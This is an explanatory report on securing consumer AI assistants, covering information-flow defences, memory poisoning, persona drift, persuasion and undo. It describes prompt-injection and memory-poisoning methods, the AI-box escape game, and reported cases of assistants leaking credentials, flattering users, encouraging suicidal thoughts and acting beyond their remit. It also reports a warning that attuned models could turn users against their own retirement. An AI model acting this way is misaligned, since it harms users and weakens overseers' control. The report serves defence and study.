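If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the instruction fails because the planning model never sees it and the second model can't send anything. The hidden text could still change the file name, for example by making the second model return "tax return" instead of "picnic plan". The program's steps would stay the same, but it would send the wrong file unless the check before sending stopped it. *The LLMbda Calculus (2026)* reran CaMeL with these checks switched off, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the checks on, all attacks failed.

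The checks use information-flow control, a method that attaches labels to data and carries them over to anything made from it. One label records whether the data is trusted. Anything derived from Dana's email is untrusted, including the file name. Another label lists who may read the data. When a reply combines two sources, only people allowed to read both may receive it:

Readers of the reply = readers of the email ∩ readers of the file

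If only the user and Dana may read the email, but Omar may also read the picnic plan, a reply containing both may go to Dana but not to Omar. If the reply to Dana also contains the tax return, which only the user and an accountant may read, the software blocks it or asks the user. The software would also stop a legitimate file that the user had forgotten to share with Dana, so the added safety leaves some tasks unfinished.

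This protection can greatly reduce an assistant's usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 cases in which CaMeL resisted an attack but didn't finish the user's task. In 4,706 of them, CaMeL made at most two tool calls, often ending with retrieved text instead of an answer, so some of its safety came from stopping early.

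Other designs reduce task completion less. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that lets the planning model read untrusted data when it must but then restricts its later actions. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. With the rules switched off, the extra machinery alone reduced completed tasks by 6.3%.

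Summers and colleagues found that the response to a blocked action also affects how many tasks an assistant completes. On *AgentDyn*'s tasks, ending the job at the first violation cut the completion rate by 36.2%. Telling the assistant which rule the action broke and where to find acceptable data raised it by 6.5% over having no defence. Their system completed 61% of tasks with no successful attacks. A model wrote the rules for each task and the researchers checked them by hand, but a consumer product couldn't have people check the rules for every request.

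Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that completion rates alone don't show one benefit of such tracking. It lets an assistant ask for approval only when an action breaks a rule, instead of before every consequential action. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, their design completed 59.1% of tasks without needing any approval, compared with 24.3% for a basic assistant. Fewer prompts could also reduce approval fatigue, although the researchers assumed that people would answer the remaining prompts correctly.

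Assistants that operate a screen are harder to protect, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a planning model wrote out every likely branch of a task before any model viewed the screen. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Planted text couldn't add new steps, but a fake cookie notice could still trick the assistant into clicking an advertisement, because the plan already included closing such notices.

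McKerchar found that none of the mainstream programming assistants had adopted CaMeL or a similar design. These designs require someone to decide who may read each file, and Willison doubts that ordinary users should have to think about security rules at all.

Some requests, such as "do everything on the list in this email", also tell the assistant to follow instructions in untrusted text. Kolluri and colleagues let the user endorse the email once, so a list of ten jobs needs one approval instead of ten. The software then treats every line of the email as trusted. A user who overlooks a harmful item on the list has still approved it, like the Anthropic employee who ran the researcher's prompt.

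## What the assistant remembers between sessions

Using separate sessions to compare hotels and read email is safer only if nothing harmful passes between them, and memory is designed to pass information between sessions. Lampson prevented this by requiring confined programs to keep nothing from one call to the next. Few people would want an assistant that remembers nothing, because they would have to tell it their sister's home station every time they booked her a train.

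### How stored information gets back to the model

Saving a memory doesn't normally change the model. The runtime stores text outside it and later adds some of that text to what the model reads. The storage takes several forms:

| Form | Example | How it returns to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Saved facts | The sister lives near York station | The runtime adds the fact to the text for a new session |
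| Past conversations | A chat about last year's visit | The runtime finds relevant passages and adds them |
| Files in a workspace | A travel plan, or a file of general instructions | The runtime loads some files at the start, and the assistant opens others as needed |
| State of a scheduled task | Notes from a nightly check of train fares | The runtime loads the task's instructions and notes when the task runs |

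Products combine these forms. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes an older version that keeps a list of separate facts and a newer one that continually updates a broader summary. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. It searches these sources only when doing so seems likely to improve a response, so a passage could go unused for months until the user asks a relevant question.

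Some of this material, such as emails, comes from other people. OpenAI also lets users of its Atlas browser opt in to memories based on summaries of the web pages they visit. The assistant may therefore store memories that the user never dictated, based on text written by strangers.

A scheduled task can start without a new message from the user, so it may reload old notes and act on them while the user is asleep. Sheasha explains that Muse runs these tasks on its virtual machine.

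Logins can persist too. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a dot that signs in to a website with the user's approval stays signed in until the website's session expires. A later task can use the login without the model reading it.

### What survives when a session ends

The container that runs code for claude.ai is safe partly because Anthropic wipes it after each session. If a planted instruction makes Claude write a harmful program there, the program disappears with the container. Anthropic warns that a growing share of what its assistants read survives the session, including product memory, instruction files, shared folders and the stored state of scheduled tasks. The assistant can reread an instruction planted in any of these every time it starts.

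Memory can cause problems even without an attacker. Suppose a man's assistant books trains for his sister, who moves from York to Leeds. The assistant may keep booking her trains from York, and he might correct one booking without realising that the old station is still in memory. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an assistant can keep acting on a false premise long after the original source has gone.

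A remembered permission is more dangerous than a remembered detail such as a station. Suppose a user lets an assistant buy several cheap tickets during a busy week, and it saves the note "happy for me to book travel". The note has no spending limit and the runtime doesn't enforce it, so it isn't a standing rule, but months later it could still make an expensive booking look authorised. Real permissions can also outlast their purpose. For example, the old Claude Cowork sessions still had access to a folder when the user reopened them.

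Clearing an assistant's whole memory to remove one bad entry may also delete safety instructions. Matt Robb, for example, told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him, and that instruction works only while Muse remembers it.

### Memory poisoning

Memory poisoning means planting false information or instructions in an assistant's memory. It lets an attacker spread a prompt injection over several sessions instead of having to succeed in one. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a hypothetical attack based on cases that three security researchers had reported, and credited Johann Rehberger with the first finding.

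In one scenario, a user opens a shared document containing hidden instructions to leak the user's schedule. The assistant reads the document but does nothing unusual. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant saves the attacker's text to memory. The attacker then receives every update to the schedule. By then, the user has little reason to suspect the document.

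In NebuSec's laboratory attack on Muse, a single web page altered stored memories. Text can also persist in places that nobody designed as memory. After the test in which Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address, Anthropic's staff shared the successful prompt on their workplace messaging service, Slack. Someone pointed out that some of the company's own assistants read Slack, so the staff added a distinctive string of characters to the thread that would help them notice if an assistant picked up the prompt.

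The best evidence of memory poisoning in everyday use comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant instructions that favoured them. Each button opened the reader's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asked for a summary of the page and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. One financial blog wanted assistants to remember it as "the go-to source for Crypto and Finance related topics". The most aggressive prompts contained complete advertising copy.

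Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies. In its summary, Microsoft gives the number as "over 50", across 14 industries. The count is good evidence that companies tried to influence assistants' memories, but it doesn't show how often people clicked the links or how often the prompts altered a memory. Microsoft writes that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, but it gives no success rate.

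The true number of attempts is probably higher, because Microsoft counted only links it saw in email. The searches it recommends to security teams look for words such as "remember" and "trusted source", which a subtler prompt could avoid. Anyone can copy the technique, because a free software package, CiteMET, provides ready-made code for the buttons.

Several of the prompts promoted health or financial sites, and a biased recommendation there could do more harm than one for accounting software. Microsoft adds that an assistant told to trust a whole site might also trust the site's comment section. A company's marketing could then make it easier for a stranger to plant a more harmful instruction in the comments.

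These links also get around an important defence. Their text appears in the box where the user types, so the assistant receives it as the user's own request, like the prompt that the Anthropic employee ran for the researcher.

For any of these attacks to work, the assistant has to store the planted text, retrieve it later and follow it. Let *s* be the chance that it stores the text, and *q* the chance in each later session that it both retrieves and follows it. Over *m* sessions:

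Chance that the text affects at least one session = *s* × [1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ]

If *s* is 10% and *q* is 1%, the chance of an effect in the next session is only 0.1%, but for someone who starts ten sessions a day, the chance of at least one effect within 30 days is 9.5%. Halving *q* would reduce that to 7.8%, while halving *s* would reduce it to 4.8%. Over a long period, a check before storage therefore reduces the risk more than an equally effective check in each later session. These figures are invented, and the formula treats sessions as independent, although a real attacker might write the text so that the assistant retrieves it only when the user asks about a particular topic, such as investments.

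### Checking memories before storage and use

Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, checks memories before storing them. Classifiers look for planted instructions and remove them, and a second check compares each explicit request to save a memory with what the user wanted. The second check should work better against an instruction hidden in a document than against a "Summarize with AI" link, which puts the instruction to remember in what looks like the user's own request. Microsoft reports that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported attacks on Copilot.

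A stricter rule would stop certain sources from creating memories at all. In ChatGPT, some connected sources and app calls already block new memories, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance plan* (2026), accepted in August, would let an operator keep material from email or a particular contact out of memory, and would enforce this in software rather than by prompting the model to comply. However, the assistant could still edit files directly during an excluded session, so a planted instruction might get into a workspace file even though the memory system had rejected it.

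The plan would also record where each memory came from, so that an operator could delete everything derived from one session, person or type of source. OpenClaw could not do this when its developers accepted the plan. Without such a record, a user who discovers a malicious email has to guess which memories it influenced.

Recording the source of each memory would also extend the data tracking that CaMeL performs within a task to later sessions. If the runtime saves text from a stranger's email without its "untrusted" label, the assistant can mistake it for the user's own preference the next day. ChatGPT sometimes lists the past chats, files or emails that contributed to a response, which can help a user trace a strange recommendation. OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor.

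Microsoft recommends checking memories again before use, for relevance, age and signs of tampering. Anthropic expects that classifiers will need to check stored text more often when a session starts. Such checks may catch an instruction to send files to an unknown address, but a memory such as "prefers this hotel chain" reads the same whether the user or the hotel chain put it there. A classifier would need the memory's source to tell the two cases apart.

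Expiry works even when nobody notices that a memory is false. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory once a system no longer needs it. In the example above, erasing the planted text after a week would reduce the chance of an effect from 9.5% to about 5%. A single expiry period would suit few users, because a hotel booking stops being useful after the trip while a nut allergy may last for life. OpenAI lists search, sorting, automatic prioritisation and version history among its controls for saved memories, but no expiry date.

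### Viewing, separating and avoiding memory

Microsoft 365 Copilot lets users view saved memories, delete individual ones or turn memory off. It also records memory updates in an organisation's audit log, which helps a company's security staff more than a person managing their own account. Meta AI, Meta's chat assistant, lists the details it remembers, and users can delete an entry or ask the assistant to forget it.

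ChatGPT's older list of saved memories is similarly easy to inspect. The newer summary can cover more of a user's life, and the user can correct it, but OpenAI says it may omit details ChatGPT can still use. A user therefore can't rule out suspicious memories by reading the summary. OpenAI lets some users switch back to the older list.

Dots, OpenAI's always-on product, give users less control over memory than the ordinary chat does. They share memories with ChatGPT, but users "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories", according to OpenAI's help page as quoted by Xcelcor. Dots have an activity page that lists their work, which could reveal an unwanted action but wouldn't let the user remove the memory behind it.

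Separating memory by task limits how far a mistake or planted instruction can spread. With ChatGPT's project-only memory, chats can refer to other conversations in the same project, but nothing passes into or out of the project. A misleading hotel review saved in a holiday project would stay out of a project about the user's finances. But the user has to set up the separation in advance, and many ordinary requests, such as planning a holiday within a budget, need information from more than one project.

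In ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI turns the newer memory off by default and tells users not to enter protected health information while using it. An administrator decides whether to make it available. People who discuss a diagnosis in a personal account have to decide for themselves whether to use memory.

The simplest protection is a session that saves nothing. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't create or update memories, but they can still use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting. If the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary chat and can then create or update memories. OpenAI allows limited use of earlier context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even when personalisation is off.

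Locked chats are easy to confuse with temporary ones. *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (Tronco, 2026) explains that locking hides a conversation from the user's history and search but doesn't change how OpenAI stores it or uses it for training. New messages in a locked chat don't personalise other chats, but ChatGPT keeps anything it remembered before the user locked the chat.

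### What deletion removes

Suppose ChatGPT reads the sister's new address in a connected Gmail account and uses it in a chat. The address may then be in the original email, the chat, a saved memory and the memory summary. Disconnecting Gmail stops new access, but the copies remain. OpenAI's help pages, including one on how OpenAI keeps and deletes chats, describe what each control removes:

| Action in ChatGPT | Effect | What remains |
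|---|---|---|
| Disconnect an app | Stops new access to its data | Chats, saved files and memories |
| Delete a chat | Removes the chat and any app data kept in it | Any separate saved memory |
| Delete a saved memory | Stops its use in future responses | Mentions in past chats, and possibly logs for up to 30 days |
| Select "Don't mention this again" | Makes ChatGPT refer to the information less | The original source |
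| Turn off "Reference chat history" | Schedules details remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats themselves and any saved memories |

OpenAI says that users who want to remove a remembered fact fully should delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, then check every other source. Checking other sources also matters after a poisoning attack, because if the user deletes the planted memory but leaves the malicious email in a connected mailbox, the assistant may read it again.

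Turning off ChatGPT's Memory setting stops further sharing between ChatGPT and a dot but doesn't delete anything the dot already has. Clearing the dot's cookies signs it out of websites but doesn't change what it remembers. A user can delete the whole dot, though that is drastic if only one fact is wrong. Sataua reports that people can also ask OpenAI to delete or correct their personal information.

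Muse users can disconnect a service at any time and tell Muse to "forget" specific things, according to Meta. In its launch announcement, Meta did not specify whether forgetting erases every stored copy or only stops Muse from using the information. The archive that Peter James obtained from Muse contained both memory files and activity logs, so a fact removed from a memory file might still be in a log on the same virtual machine.

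Disconnecting an assistant quickly may not help much either. Ebrahim Bagheri told Sataua that an assistant with access to a credit card account can take in the whole transaction history within seconds.

Deleting data from an assistant does not delete copies that other companies have already received. ChatGPT may use a remembered location or diet to write a web search, and it may share relevant memories with a connected app, whose provider handles them under its own privacy policy. If James erased everything in Muse, 6.8 gigabytes would remain in his Google Drive. Robb cannot remove his address from the buyer's messages by deleting data from Muse.

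Users can partly test deletion themselves by telling the assistant an invented fact, such as an unusual name for a pet, deleting it everywhere they can, and asking about the pet in a new session. If the assistant gives the name, the deletion failed. If it doesn't, it may still have the name, because "Don't mention this again" could also stop it from bringing up the name without deleting the source. Users can't confirm that the name is gone, because that would require searching the provider's storage and logs.

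## Attachment to an assistant's personality

Memory also gives an assistant a shared history with its user, and some users grow fond of the assistant. Permission prompts and standing rules depend on a person's judgement, and people judge a request partly by who is making it, so a fond user may approve requests they would otherwise refuse. Critics of AI boxing (confining an AI to an isolated system) had the same worry about the person guarding the box, because the AI could talk that person into opening it.

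### The AI-box experiment

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, was arguing with people who believed they could simply refuse to release a dangerous AI. He offered to test this in a private text chat. He would play the AI, and the other person would play a gatekeeper with sole power to let it out. If the gatekeeper still refused after at least two hours, Yudkowsky would pay him $10.

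He played Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, with $20 at stake in the second game. He then wrote rules for future games. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper releases the AI voluntarily. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may resist by any means, including stubbornness. Afterwards, the players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to reveal more.

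The web page *AI-Box Experiment* lists five games, three of which the AI player won. Other people also played the game, including Tuxedage, who reports a win in each role in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Another account is titled *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". There were only five games, and he said he would play only against people who advocated boxing and could not imagine being persuaded. Because of the secrecy, outsiders can't check how the AI player won. A gatekeeper might have accepted an argument about the game rather than about the AI, for example that a reported loss would make other people take the danger seriously. Both players were human, so the game doesn't measure how persuasive a real AI would be or how well a trained guard would resist one.

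The set-up of Yudkowsky's AI-box game applies to consumer assistants better than its results do. Each user is a gatekeeper, and there are millions of them. Yudkowsky's opponents had resolved to refuse one enormous request, whereas people install an assistant intending to grant most of its small ones. Users can close the app or ask a friend, which the game forbids, but they may also like the assistant. Even an assistant that isn't trying to escape could ask for something harmful because it followed a planted instruction or misread a request.

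### How a provider makes a persona

A language model trained only to predict text can continue a conversation in the voice of almost any character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes how further training teaches it to play one particular character, a helpful and harmless assistant. For this training, developers use examples of good conversations, people's ratings of responses and written principles.

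A provider can then adjust the character without retraining the model. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026 by changing the system prompt, the instructions a provider places ahead of the conversation. Users can also choose a style and adjust warmth and emoji use. Memory adds continuity, since the assistant can ask how the sister's visit went.

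An avatar may change how the user responds, even though the model stays the same. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of animated AI characters, cites earlier research in which human-like cues increased compliance by giving people a sense of social presence.

### Why the persona drifts

Lu and colleagues measured how firmly three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, keep to the assistant character. They had each model answer 240 questions while playing 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost, and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing text. They then calculated a direction in those numbers:

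Assistant Axis = average activations as the default assistant − average activations in the other roles

A model's position along this axis indicates how closely it keeps to its default character. The researchers had other AI models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to the assistant character when discussing programming or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

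A model that has drifted from its assistant persona isn't always dangerous. Playing an angel moved a model about as far from that persona as playing a demon did, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Overall, the correlation between drift and harmful answers was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52.

A conversation's content may matter more than its length. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which a Llama 2 model drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. But Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the model's position, and that practical questions tended to bring the assistant character back. The assistant might therefore be steadier when booking a user's train ticket than when discussing a bereavement earlier in the same conversation.

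To limit drift, the researchers set a minimum position on the axis, a method they call activation capping. Let *h* be the activations at one layer of the model, *v* the direction of the axis (with length 1) and *τ* the minimum:

New *h* = *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

If the model's position, *h*·*v*, is above the minimum, the last term is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of *v* to raise it to the minimum. In Qwen and Llama, capping several layers at once cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that used a role to get around the model's training, without lowering performance on four tests of ability.

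Capping needs access to the model's internals, so a provider could use it but a user of a closed product could not. It also keeps the model close to whatever character training gave it, including any tendency to flatter users.

### GPT-4o and the power to change an assistant

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update, which reached all users on 25 April 2025, caused GPT-4o to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. In some cases, memory made the effect worse.

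Before the launch, the update had scored well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went ahead. OpenAI later said that launching the update was "the wrong call". User approval is a poor way to check for flattery, because people tend to like being flattered.

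OpenAI corrected the update quickly, changing the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and starting to restore the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and none of them had to install anything to receive the correction. Few safety measures reach so many people so fast, though OpenAI had delivered the faulty update the same way.

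Withdrawing GPT-4o altogether proved harder. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, quotes release notes of 7 August 2025 announcing the model's retirement as GPT-5 arrived. Consumers got no transition period, and their old conversations opened in GPT-5. The next day, after protests, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal.

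OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice, announcing on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time the removal went ahead. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models had adopted some of the warmth people missed. The percentage understates the attachment somewhat, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so even 0.1% could have meant hundreds of thousands of people.

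OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that business customers could use GPT-4o in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April and that developers still had access to it. OpenAI has since given longer notice for some models. In May 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4.5 in 30 days and o3 in 90.

Research suggests that affection was only part of the reason for the protests. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign. About 27% expressed a relationship with the model, while 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which classified roughly 57,000 posts, also found complaints about short notice and unready replacements, which users would also make if a company abruptly withdrew other popular software, such as a spreadsheet program.

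Users' attachment to a model can make it harder to withdraw for safety reasons. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can influence users until they actively oppose its retirement. Users objected when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, without the model organising them. If OpenAI had withdrawn it because of a serious danger, it would have faced the same angry customers, though it might have been more willing to resist them.

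Some users also tried to get around the retirement by building their own versions of GPT-4o. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described these efforts days before the model left ChatGPT. Home-made versions may lack ChatGPT's safeguards, so withdrawing a persona can leave its most attached users less protected.

Replacing the model beneath an assistant while keeping its name creates a risk. A user may have set "allow" rules after months with the old model, and those rules would still apply to the new one. Zhang and colleagues found that models differ in how often they overreach, so the user's experience with the old model would be weak evidence about the new one.

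### Can an assistant talk its user into things?

The best evidence that AI can change people's minds comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. The researchers measured each effect against a chat about an unrelated topic.

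| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to Claude raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, while talking to a fundraiser raised them by 6.6 pence.

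Charm doesn't seem to explain most of the AI's advantage over the debaters. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. An assistant could therefore persuade a user who isn't fond of it.

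Changing people's minds covertly is much harder than changing them openly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

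The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into a debate. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise argues that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world.

This is less reassuring for an assistant that acts. A permission prompt brings up the subject at the moment of decision, so the assistant doesn't have to wait for the user to raise it. The assistant also needs to persuade the user only briefly. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months and found that the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That fading limits the effect on an election months away, but it doesn't reverse a payment the user approved while still persuaded.

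None of these experiments tested whether people approve riskier actions from an assistant they like. Yan's experiment compared permission designs, not personalities. A direct test would show people identical requests, including some they should refuse, from a warm, familiar assistant and from a neutral one, and compare the approvals.

The indirect evidence doesn't settle whether a warm persona would get more approvals than a plain one. Research on human-like cues suggests that it would. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that point the other way. Participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and an AI wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded than those who thought they were talking to a person. In pilot studies, many people considered an AI's position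 fixed, so arguing seemed pointless. Users might therefore argue more with an assistant that seemed more human.

### Rules for personas

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. A section added in October 2025 discourages language that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant, even if they see it as a companion. In December, the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17, including that models should refuse to take part in sexualised or violent role-play and do more to encourage users to involve trusted adults. It estimates users' ages in most markets to identify those under 18. In March 2026, it reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in one model's replies.

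These measures shape the model's tendencies and aren't strictly containment. Some laws also place requirements on providers. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires providers to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure where a reasonable person could mistake a companion chatbot for a human. For users the provider knows are minors, it also requires a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. Both laws require a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

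The legislators had long conversations in mind, and a reminder every three hours does little about a ten-second purchase or a task that runs overnight without any conversation. California's law also exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, so people could dispute whether it covers an assistant that books trains and also discusses its user's divorce.

Disclosure may not change decisions even when people read it. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share who chose the better one fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their answer made no difference. A warning at the right moment may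 work better. *Whale You Go Green?* cites research in which such a warning reduced compliance with manipulative messages.

A provider could also keep the persona out of the permission prompt by having ordinary software write it in a fixed format that shows the amount, the recipient and whether the user can undo the action. The assistant couldn't argue its case in the prompt, though it still could in the chat beforehand. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, limiting speed and length removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters. A short prompt might also reduce the assistant's influence on approvals, but the study didn't test that.

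### The case for leaving attachment alone

Many people would object to any of this as a judgement on their private lives. Adults become attached to books, pets and radio presenters, and nobody treats this as a safety fault. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user who said GPT-4o helped them through anxiety and depression. A comment collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compares its removal to losing a companion. For these people, the sudden withdrawal was itself a harm, and a provider that discourages reliance may take away something they value without offering a replacement. OpenAI accepts part of this argument when it promises to treat "adults like adults" and gives them control over ChatGPT's warmth.

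Persuasion isn't always a fault in an assistant. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes it from manipulation because persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. An assistant uses the same ability that worries critics when it talks a user out of sending money to a scammer.

The benefits are uncertain too. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness and led people to meet more others in person, and the difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. But 84.4% of participants used AI mostly for productivity, and some reported asking other people for help they would otherwise have got from an assistant. The assistant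 had replaced this contact more because it was convenient than because people were fond of it, so making it colder wouldn't necessarily bring the contact back.

A provider can contain an assistant without deciding how fond of it people should be. For example, a spending cap on the card works the same way however the user feels about the assistant, as long as raising the cap takes more than a click in the middle of a friendly conversation.

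## Undoing what the assistant has done

A spending cap limits how much an assistant can lose on a bad purchase, but it doesn't recover the money. Undo reduces the damage after an action goes wrong, whether the cause was a vague instruction, a planted email or a user's misplaced trust. It works only if something remains to restore and someone notices the problem in time.

### Three questions about an action

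Whether an action is reversible depends on whether anyone can restore the earlier state, who can do it, and before what deadline.

| Action | Can anyone restore the earlier state? | Who? | Before what deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | Yes, if an older version exists | The user | Before the storage service discards the version |
| Permanently delete a file | Only from a copy kept elsewhere | Whoever controls the copy | Before the copy expires |
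| Send a message | Yes before delivery, but not once somebody has read it | The user | Often within seconds |
| Buy something | Partly, because a refund returns money but not time | The seller or card company | The end of the return or dispute period |
| Disclose an address | No | Nobody | None |
| Arrange a meeting | Yes, until it costs someone a journey | The user, by telling the other person | Before the other person sets out |

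The second question is easy to overlook. OpenClaw had enough access to cancel a stranger's gym reservation but couldn't give it back.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) count an earlier state as exactly restorable only if somebody recorded it in full, the user already has the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Muse's disclosure of Matt Robb's address fails the last condition, so no backup could reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi put refunds in a separate class, "compensable", for actions that a further step can offset at a limited and predictable cost.

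They labelled 536 tools that assistants can connect to. Of the 203 that change something, they classed 115 as irreversible and only 31 as exactly restorable. These are draft labels, and many of the tools are for programmers and businesses. Sufi later reviewed 150 tools, including all 31, and rated only two as exactly restorable. The review wasn't independent and mostly consisted of approving ratings that an AI proposed, but it suggests that the draft labels were too optimistic.

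The name of an action may not be enough to tell whether it can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored the text from an ordinary text box, but Safari did not. None of them restored unsaved text from a rich-text editor, which many webmail sites use. An assistant that closes a tab may therefore destroy a half-written email on one computer and do no harm on another. The browsers ran under different conditions, so the results aren't a fair ranking of them.

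### How undo works

The simplest mechanisms postpone the action. An assistant can save a message as a draft for the user to send, or the mail service can hold the message for a while after the assistant sends it. Gmail lets users choose a delay of up to 30 seconds, which suits a person who spots a mistake just after clicking "send". If an assistant sends emails at 3 am, the delay would have to last until the user could check them in the morning, and urgent replies would arrive too late.

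Other mechanisms keep the earlier state. A trash folder holds deleted items for a period, version history saves older versions of a file as it changes, and a snapshot copies a whole folder or computer at one moment. If the assistant overwrites a file, version history and snapshots help, but a trash folder doesn't.

Restoring an old copy can also erase work done since the assistant's edit. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an assistant edited a file, somebody else changed it, and the researchers then restored the copy from before the assistant's edit. This erased the later change in all eight cases. They also tried a three-way merge, which compares the old copy, the assistant's version and the current file. When the later change was in a different paragraph, the merge removed the assistant's edit and kept the later change. When both changes affected the same line, it left the file unchanged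 for a person to resolve.

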